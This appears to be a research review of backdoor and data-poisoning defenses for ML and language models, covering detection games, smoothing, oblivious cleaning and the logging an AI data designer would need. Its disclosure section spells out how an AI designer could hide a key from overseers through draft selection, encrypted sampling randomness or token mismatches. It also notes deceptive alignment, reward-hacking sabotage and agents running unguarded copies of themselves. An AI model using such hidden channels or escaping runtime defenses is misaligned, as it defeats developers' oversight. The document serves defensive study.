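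*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses such puzzles to prove that, for some language models, every filter that runs much faster than the model will miss some harmful instructions hidden in prompts. A forecaster that uses much less computation than the training run could have the same weakness, if the run can execute programs contained in its data.

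Limiting the designer's computation is still useful because it limits the number of attempts. Ten private tests gave the designer a 97% chance of success against the earlier forecaster that wrongly passes 30% of harmful data sets, but two tests give only 51%. If the forecaster replays the training run, each private test takes as much computation as training, and few designers could run ten.

A tight limit on the designer's computation also rules out the most demanding constructions, such as those that need indistinguishability obfuscation, until someone finds a faster method. If the designer is an AI, the limit would have to cover its tools as well. A language model that can't run code would probably struggle to compute a digital signature, but it could easily copy one from its prompt.

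### A designer without secrets

Anyone who has the key to one of these backdoors, such as the secret vector in the Fourier construction, can expose the backdoor as easily as use it.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), the paper on which ARC's post is based, describes a backdoor that is even better hidden. The original program uses a secret key to give every input a bit that nobody can efficiently predict without the key. The attacker changes the bit for a single input, the trigger, and obfuscates the program. Even a defender who has both the obfuscated program and the trigger can't efficiently tell that the trigger is special. But a defender who also has the key can compute the correct bit and compare it with the program's output.

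Asking the designer for the key won't work, because a dishonest designer will say there isn't one. This is why ARC's list includes access to the attacker's *computational trace*, a record of every step of its computation. ARC suggests this as an analogy for observing a model's training. For data, the trace would show the forecaster every step the designer took to produce D, including the creation of any key.

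The inequality s ≥ c − ε would then no longer rule out a good forecaster, because the key in the trace would distinguish a backdoored run from an honest one. A working forecaster would still have to recognize the key somewhere in a very long record.

### What disclosure would require of an AI designer

The developer would first need a complete log that identifies the designer's exact weights and records the instructions it received, everything it read, its written reasoning, and all the code it ran. In the experiments on number sequences, researchers needed an elaborate search to recover the teacher's hidden one-sentence instruction, which such a log would have included.

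The log must also include discarded drafts, because a designer can convey information by choosing which drafts to keep. A designer who writes two versions of every example and keeps one can encode one bit per example, so 256 examples are enough for a 256-bit key. The developer could prevent this by fixing the selection rule in advance.

A designer can also hide information in the randomness used to generate text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and random bits determine which one it writes. Ball and colleagues use a reversible sampling method, so someone with the model can recover those bits from the text. If a designer replaces the bits with an encrypted message, which also looks random, a forecaster could read all of the text without being able to tell it from the model's ordinary output.

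Public randomness closes this channel because it leaves the designer no random choices of its own. The designer first commits to its instructions, and several parties then jointly draw the seed used to generate the text, just as they would for the training run.

The developer must then check that the designer followed the log, by running the same model with the same instructions and seed. Small differences in rounding can make the results differ, as they can when replaying a training run. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs, even though the model always picked the most likely token.

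Their method tolerates such differences. A trusted copy of the model processes the finished text and computes which token it would have generated at each position with the same seed. If the recorded token differs, the method measures how close the copy came to generating it. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are typically only two or three candidates. Checking the text is faster than generating it because the copy can process all positions at once.

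The remaining mismatches still leave a designer some freedom. In a data set of a million tokens, up to 20,000 mismatches would look normal, and the designer could encode a key by choosing between two tokens at a few hundred of those positions. A developer can remove this freedom by regenerating the text on its own machines and training on the new copy.

None of these checks help if a training run put a secret into the designer's weights before the log began. The designer can then follow its instructions exactly and still produce poisoned data, and the developer's copy of the designer will reproduce the same data. Subliminal learning shows that this is possible in a mild form. The developer would therefore also need records of the designer's own training, and of whatever system wrote the data for that training, and so on back to a model it has other reasons to trust.

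### Tamper-proof data records

A more modest proposal is to record the data but not the computation behind them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, mainly addresses attackers who use training data to give a model a secret loyalty to some person or group. In its preferred plan, an AI company prevents anyone from swapping a widely deployed model for another, audits every trained model, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all the training data. The company can then filter the data before training, or use them later to guide an audit.

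The note also considers a plan without the data record, which it describes as probably insufficient in the long run, and a plan with audits alone. It suggests that frontier AI companies probably have only audits at present.

A tamper-proof record stops an attacker from adding examples that nobody has checked. In the forecasting game, the forecaster sees all of D, and the record ensures that this assumption holds in practice. But it doesn't make a poisoned example easier to recognize.

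Forethought acknowledges that an attacker with access to a half-trained model might be able to write innocuous-looking data tailored to that model. The note suggests that companies use data generated midway through training only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Properly vetting data written by an AI system would require something close to the full log described above.

### Harm that nobody planted

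Harmful behavior can also arise when nobody intends it. Narang and colleagues describe a case in which researchers fine-tuned a model on bird names without noticing that the names were archaic. The model then behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even in unrelated conversations. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that a model that learns to exploit flaws in its scoring during reinforcement learning can become broadly misaligned and even attempt sabotage.

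If nobody is trying to mislead the forecaster, its track record is informative. For example, if it has caught all of the last 300 harmful runs and future runs are of the same kind, we can be 95% confident that it will miss fewer than about 1% of the harmful ones. The same record would mean little against a hostile designer, who could look for a kind of data set that isn't among the 300.

Repeated attempts are also less dangerous when the designer is honest. Suppose 10% of an honest designer's data sets are harmful, and the forecaster passes 30% of harmful sets and 95% of harmless ones. About 3.4% of the sets that pass are then harmful. This figure stays the same if the designer draws a new data set after each rejection and doesn't learn from the rejections. A hostile designer submits only harmful sets, so every set that passes is harmful.

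In the accidental case, nobody holds a key either, but people can find natural triggers after training and exploit them. A forecaster that assumes the data is honest therefore still can't assume that users are. Besides the tennis ball in ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues mention deer antlers in CIFAR-10. Adding antlers to pictures of other things makes models more likely to classify those pictures as deer.

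### Training as an adversary

Assuming that nobody planted the behavior is least reassuring when the model itself has a reason to hide it. *Deceptive alignment* is the possibility that a model deliberately behaves well in training so that it can act on other goals later. ARC treats this as a kind of backdoor, where the original model is a reliably cooperative one, the backdoored model is a deceptive one, and the trigger is any clue that training is over. The training process takes the role of the attacker.

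In support of this view, ARC's Jacob Hilton says in a talk about the work that current methods such as reinforcement learning improve average behavior well but give no good guarantees about the worst case. ARC argues that training does little to favor a cooperative model over a deceptive one, because the two act alike on almost all training inputs. The situations in which they differ depend on the deceptive model's careful reasoning about whether it is still in training, rather than on chance, so a defense that works only against accidental flaws could fail.

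An adversary without limits always wins, so any formal model has to limit the adversary somehow, and ARC concedes that any particular limit may be unrealistic. In ARC's game, the trigger is chosen at random, which is not how real training works. Some defenses that win the game seem to exploit this randomness, including one that trains new models on the suspect model's answers and has them vote. ARC doubts that this defense would work against deceptive alignment, because training a new model could produce the same deception again. The suggested trigger condition that takes a lot of computation to check might be more realistic, since a model may also need a lot of reasoning to decide whether it is still in training.

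Ordinary training is also unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function. In the experiments, language models failed to learn a cryptographic-style trigger rule from 10,000 examples, which supports this. ARC replies that a network doesn't need formal obfuscation to be unreadable, because researchers still can't explain most of what happens inside trained networks.

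The defender's strongest advantage in the accidental case is that the developer can record the data, the code, the seed and every intermediate version of the weights. This record is complete because no designer did part of the work elsewhere. A hostile designer would withhold this computational trace. Christiano and colleagues say that the trace may be enough to detect the trigger despite any obfuscation, but nobody has proved this.

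The worst-case view is therefore a good way to find out what a defense depends on, but a poor prediction of what training will usually produce. It becomes more realistic if a deceptive model emerges and the company lets it write its successor's training data, because the data's designer would then be trying to make the forecast fail.

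## Detecting a backdoor while the model runs, or disarming it unseen

A developer who can't limit the designer or the training process could still approve the training run and defend the finished model while it is in use. A runtime defense only has to handle the input that has just arrived, whereas a forecaster has to vouch for the model's behavior on every input it might receive.

Runtime detection can stop the signature backdoor, even though testing the model in advance won't find a trigger. Every trigger contains a valid signature, so a developer who finds the verification key in the weights can check each input and refuse the signed ones. Obfuscation would prevent this by hiding the key. Christiano and colleagues studied the limits of runtime detection more generally.

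### The detection game

ARC's game uses a class of functions that output 0 or 1 for every input, such as all decision trees of a certain size. ARC suggests applying the results to larger models by reading each model's output one bit at a time.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of ordinary inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws an input x* from that distribution. This is the trigger.
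3. The attacker picks a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, and it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh ordinary input, or f* with x*. The defender can read the function's full description and sample its answers to other ordinary inputs.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one.

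Guessing at random wins half the time. The defender sees only one of f and f*, and has to judge whether an answer to one input is abnormal for that function.

### Why chance draws the trigger

If the attacker could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger. Either function could then plausibly be the original.

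Drawing the trigger x* at random doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that answer 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Suppose the attacker chooses the f that answers 1 on x*, and an f* that answers 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender receives f with a random input or f* with x*, the function answers 1 at a random place, and the input almost certainly lies elsewhere. The defender can't tell the two cases apart, however much computation it uses. The attacker has in effect removed an existing backdoor instead of planting a new one.

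If x* is drawn at random after the attacker has committed to f, then f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*. The backdoored function must therefore output 1 there, so the defender can reject whenever the output is 1.

### The best possible detector

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable confidence (the probability of winning against the best attacker) is

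1 − Θ(dε),

or one half if that is larger. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the same measure of richness as in the bound for poisoned data. The functions with a single 1 have d = 1, because none of them answers 1 on two inputs at once. A richer class gives the attacker more functions that look like f almost everywhere but differ on the trigger.

The Θ leaves a constant unspecified, but the full proof shows that the confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the confidence is between 98.5% and 99.95%.

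The defense that achieves 98.5% adapts the voting method for poisoned data from the previous section. The defender samples the suspect function's outputs on ordinary inputs, learns a new function from them, and runs it on the input being checked. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most of the new functions give a different output from the suspect function.

In the example, each new function learns from 200,000 answers. Two things can go wrong:

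- The sample may include an input on which f* differs from f. The chance of this is at most 200,000 × 10⁻⁶, or 20%. Since the samples are independent, a vote among about 2,000 new functions makes this risk negligible.
- The new function may mispredict the input even if every answer in its sample is correct. The best learner does this at most 0.5% of the time on average. Voting helps less here, because one difficult input can mislead most of the new functions.

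The proof allows for false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary inputs and misses on up to 2% of triggers, and these two error rates average 1.5%. A service that handles a million ordinary requests a day could therefore have 10,000 false alarms. The 2,000 votes also require 400 million sampled answers.

The upper limit of 99.95% comes from an attacker who uses 999 rare inputs, each with probability one in a million, and puts the remaining probability on one common input. The original function labels the rare inputs at random. If the randomly drawn trigger is one of them, the attacker flips its label, and the defender can only guess whether a random label has been flipped. This happens in about 0.1% of games, and the defender loses half of those.

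For a neural network with a billion parameters, and so a VC dimension of roughly a billion, the 98.5% guarantee requires that the backdoor affect no more than one ordinary input in a trillion. Cryptographic triggers are far rarer than that. ARC argues that hidden misbehavior would have to be very rare anyway, because training would otherwise correct it, but this holds only if the training data is correctly labeled. A designer who writes the data can label triggers with the harmful answer, and training will then reinforce that answer.

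### Defenders with limited computing power

The best learner in that proof takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it instead, and the whole defense then runs in polynomial time, provided ε is small enough. About 920 votes suffice for 99% confidence.

Some classes of functions are easy to defend but hard to learn. In a large collection of random functions, any two differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't choose an f* that resembles f, and the defender can accept every input.

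For the class of all polynomial-size circuits, however, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attack is the one described earlier, in which an obfuscated program computes an unpredictable bit for every input and the attacker changes one of those bits. The proof relies on a *punctured* key, which computes the correct bit for every input except one and reveals nothing useful about the missing bit. It turns the honest case into the backdoored one in three steps:

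1. Start with the original program and a random ordinary input, and replace that input with x*. This changes nothing, because x* is also a random ordinary input.
2. Replace the program with one that contains the key punctured at x* and stores the correct bit for x* separately. Both programs give the same answer to every input, so after obfuscation no efficient test can tell them apart.
3. Flip the stored bit. Someone with only the punctured key can't tell the correct bit from a random one, so they can't tell that it has changed.

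The last case is the backdoored program together with its trigger. If an efficient defender could tell it from the first case, the defender could also detect at least one of the three changes.

Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them follow any given path that checks k different bits. The defender flags any input whose path is unusually long.

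Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender flags any path that checks 17 or more bits. Each leaf at the end of such a path receives at most one in 131,072 inputs, so fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs raise a false alarm. If the trigger's path checked at most 16 bits in both the original tree and the backdoored one, the two trees would also give different answers on every input that matches the trigger on those 32 or fewer bits. That is at least one input in 4.3 billion. If the attacker may change the answer on only one input in ten billion, the trigger's path must therefore check 17 or more bits in at least one tree. A random trigger is unlikely to have such a long path in the original tree, so the long path is almost always in the backdoored tree, where the defender sees it.

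This check takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it a *mechanistic* defense because it examines how the model computes its answer and doesn't need to learn a replacement. They would like to find similar defenses for other models, but an example by Thomas Read shows one difficulty. A logical formula can contain a part that is true only when every bit in a long list is 1, which would make a trigger easy to notice. Read rewrote such a formula, without changing its answers, so that every step receives each combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defense that looks for unusual activity at individual steps would miss the backdoor unless it first simplified the formula.

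### A trigger chosen on purpose

The impossibility result for circuits still applies to a designer who chooses the trigger, since they could choose one at random. The positive results don't extend to such a designer in the same way.

Another defense from Christiano and colleagues shows why. The defender draws one function at random from the class, favoring those that agree closely with the suspect function, and compares the two answers, instead of learning many new functions. At the setting they use, replacing f with f* changes the probability of drawing any particular function by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, whatever trigger the attacker chose. So if the functions drawn around f are wrong about some input 0.1% of the time, those drawn around f* are wrong about it at most 0.74% of the time.

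The defense is therefore weak only on inputs that functions similar to the original already tend to get wrong. A random trigger is rarely one of these, but a designer who chooses the trigger can look for them. In the example with 999 rare inputs, the designer would always pick a rare one. The defender could then distrust the model on all rare inputs, and would lose little in that example because they make up only 0.1% of the total. But almost every long prompt to a language model has never been sent before, so the same rule would reject nearly all of them.

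Key holders can also make new triggers, so blocking those that have already appeared achieves little, as Kaneko points out. Defenders could block the rest by learning the rule behind a label-poisoning backdoor, as in Kaneko's theorem, but this requires known triggers to learn from. Kaneko says these usually come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) or from investigating incidents. If they come from incidents, defenders can learn the rule only after the backdoor has done some damage.

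Training a replacement model can help even where the theorem gives no guarantee. A model with a signature backdoor answers ordinary inputs exactly as the clean model would, so a new model trained on those answers from an honestly chosen seed can't depend on the signing key. But this requires another training run, and subliminal learning shows that a less carefully hidden trait can pass to the new model through ordinary answers.

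### Adding noise to the input

Some defenses don't try to recognize triggers at all. *Randomized smoothing* runs the model h on many noisy copies of the input and averages its answers:

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where t is normal noise with standard deviation σ in every entry. A small trigger then has little effect, because the noisy copies of the original input and of the altered one largely overlap.

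Goldwasser and colleagues analyzed this in their 2022 paper for models whose output lies between −1 and 1. They prove that

|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

for every model h, however malicious, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. Smoothing also blurs correct answers. If the correct answer changes by at most L per unit of distance, and inputs are spread evenly over some region, the average error grows by at most 2Lσ√n for inputs with n entries. About 1,060 noisy copies are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, regardless of n.

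With Goldwasser and colleagues' illustrative settings, smoothing at most triples the model's error. For a million entries and an initial error of 0.05, the guarantee then limits the change in output to ¼ if the input moves by at most 0.10. Changing a single entry from 0 to 1 moves the input by 1, which the guarantee would cover only for inputs with about nine billion entries. These are worst-case bounds, though, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which smoothed networks stayed accurate. A developer can choose σ for the protection it gives, then test whether the model is still useful.

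Smoothing still needs a bound on the size of the trigger. An attacker can also make the model wrong on all inputs near a chosen one, so that its answers on the noisy copies are wrong too.

Smoothing does not remove the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose key z makes two distant inputs, x and x + z, give almost the same output. With the same noise t added to both, the first layer still maps x + t and x + z + t to almost the same point, so the outputs averaged over the noise are also almost the same.

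*Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) extends smoothing to text. It adds noise to both the fine-tuning data and the inputs, then takes a vote among the resulting models. If the trigger is small enough, the prediction matches that of a model trained on clean data, with a chosen level of confidence. A survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), reports that noise can disable triggers that need an exact match, but not more robust ones.

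### Cleaning a model without finding the backdoor

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The approach comes from older work on programs that correct their own errors.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of its sums wrong. To compute 17 + 25, a user can pick a random number such as 40, have the program compute 17 + 40 and 25 − 40, and then have it add the two results. The program returns 57, 85 and 42. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the correct sum.

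This version wouldn't stop an attacker. A program that fails on every sum involving 17 is wrong on only about 2% of sums, but it would get the first step wrong every time. A defense against a backdoor works only if each question to the model looks like an ordinary random input.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for tasks in which the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input. To find the answer for x*, the defender draws a random input x, then picks a second input x′ on the line through x and x*, chosen so that x′ taken alone is also an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs is then very likely to be accurate on both. Because the correct answers change almost linearly along the line, the defender can use the model's answers at x and x′ to estimate the answer at x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, without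 ever running the model on x* itself.

The number of questions doesn't depend on the number of entries n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But the method magnifies small errors in the model's answers. In a 100-dimensional ball, half of all random points lie in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If x* is at the center, x and x′ will usually be close together and far from x*, so a slight error in either answer tilts the line a lot. For n = 100, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 of the correct value requires a model whose outputs are within 0.00005 of the correct values on nearly all inputs.

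Within that margin of 0.1, the attacker can still choose the answer. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can compare the model with fresh, correctly labeled examples and subtract any bias. Errors then grow in proportion to n^0.9 instead of n, and the attacker can no longer shift the expected answer.

For a polynomial of degree k, the defender fits a curve to k + 1 points on the line. Errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ. With 100 entries and degree 2, this factor is already about 160,000.

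For some functions of n bits, Goldwasser and colleagues can clean the whole model at once. Any function of n bits is a weighted sum of parity functions. If the correct function uses only parities with large weights, an accurate model must contain all of them, even if it has a backdoor. The defender finds them by querying the model, then re-estimates their weights from trusted data. Only the list of candidate parities comes from the suspect model, so nothing else the attacker put into it survives. For decision trees of depth log n, this takes polynomial time, while the best known method that learns from random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps.

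In all these cases, the cleaned answers are practically the same whichever accurate model the defender starts with. The attacker may choose the input, which the detection game doesn't allow, but has no control over the true distribution of inputs and answers. The defender has to know something about that distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every distribution. Their own methods assume uniformly random inputs and fairly simple correct answers, which are very different from conversations with a language model.

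### Computing after the attack arrives

*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) gives a more general reason to defend a model at runtime. It considers honestly trained models. The attacker sees the finished model, then sends inputs meant to make it fail. Under several cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs tasks for which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the inputs can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model.

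In one of these tasks, the defender trains on about K examples and may use about √K more once the attack arrives. This is enough to withstand attackers who have about K examples of their own. Without the extra examples, every model trained on about K examples fails against some attacker who has little more than √K. If K is a million, the defender uses about a thousand extra examples, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

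The result shows that a fixed model can have a weakness that the system running it doesn't have. But the tasks are artificial and allow many valid answers to each question, so the result doesn't show that a runtime defense would stop a backdoor in a language model.

### What a reviewer can promise before training

If a company will only ever run a model behind a certain runtime defense, a reviewer has to predict whether the model and the defense together would be harmful, rather than the model alone. The defense doesn't help the reviewer predict which data set will produce a backdoor.

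With smoothing, the reviewer can say before training that no trigger below a certain size will change the output by more than a certain amount, because this is true of every smoothed model. The reviewer can't promise that the smoothed model will be accurate, but the company can test that afterwards.

The cleaning methods assume something about the task, such as that the correct answers are nearly linear. A reviewer can examine this assumption before training without trusting the data designer. After training, the company needs only a small accuracy test to decide whether the method applies, but the test examples must come from a source other than the designer.

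Detection by learning and voting is less useful to the reviewer. Its guarantee depends on how often the backdoored model differs from the original (ε), and there may be no original if the model was trained on the designer's data. The reviewer could estimate the VC dimension from the architecture but would have to guess ε. For a model that can represent arbitrary circuits, the impossibility result also rules out an efficient detector that works against every attacker, even when the triggers are random.

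Any promise of this kind also depends on the company controlling how the model runs. Someone who obtains the weights, or an AI agent that can start its own copy, can run the model without the defense.
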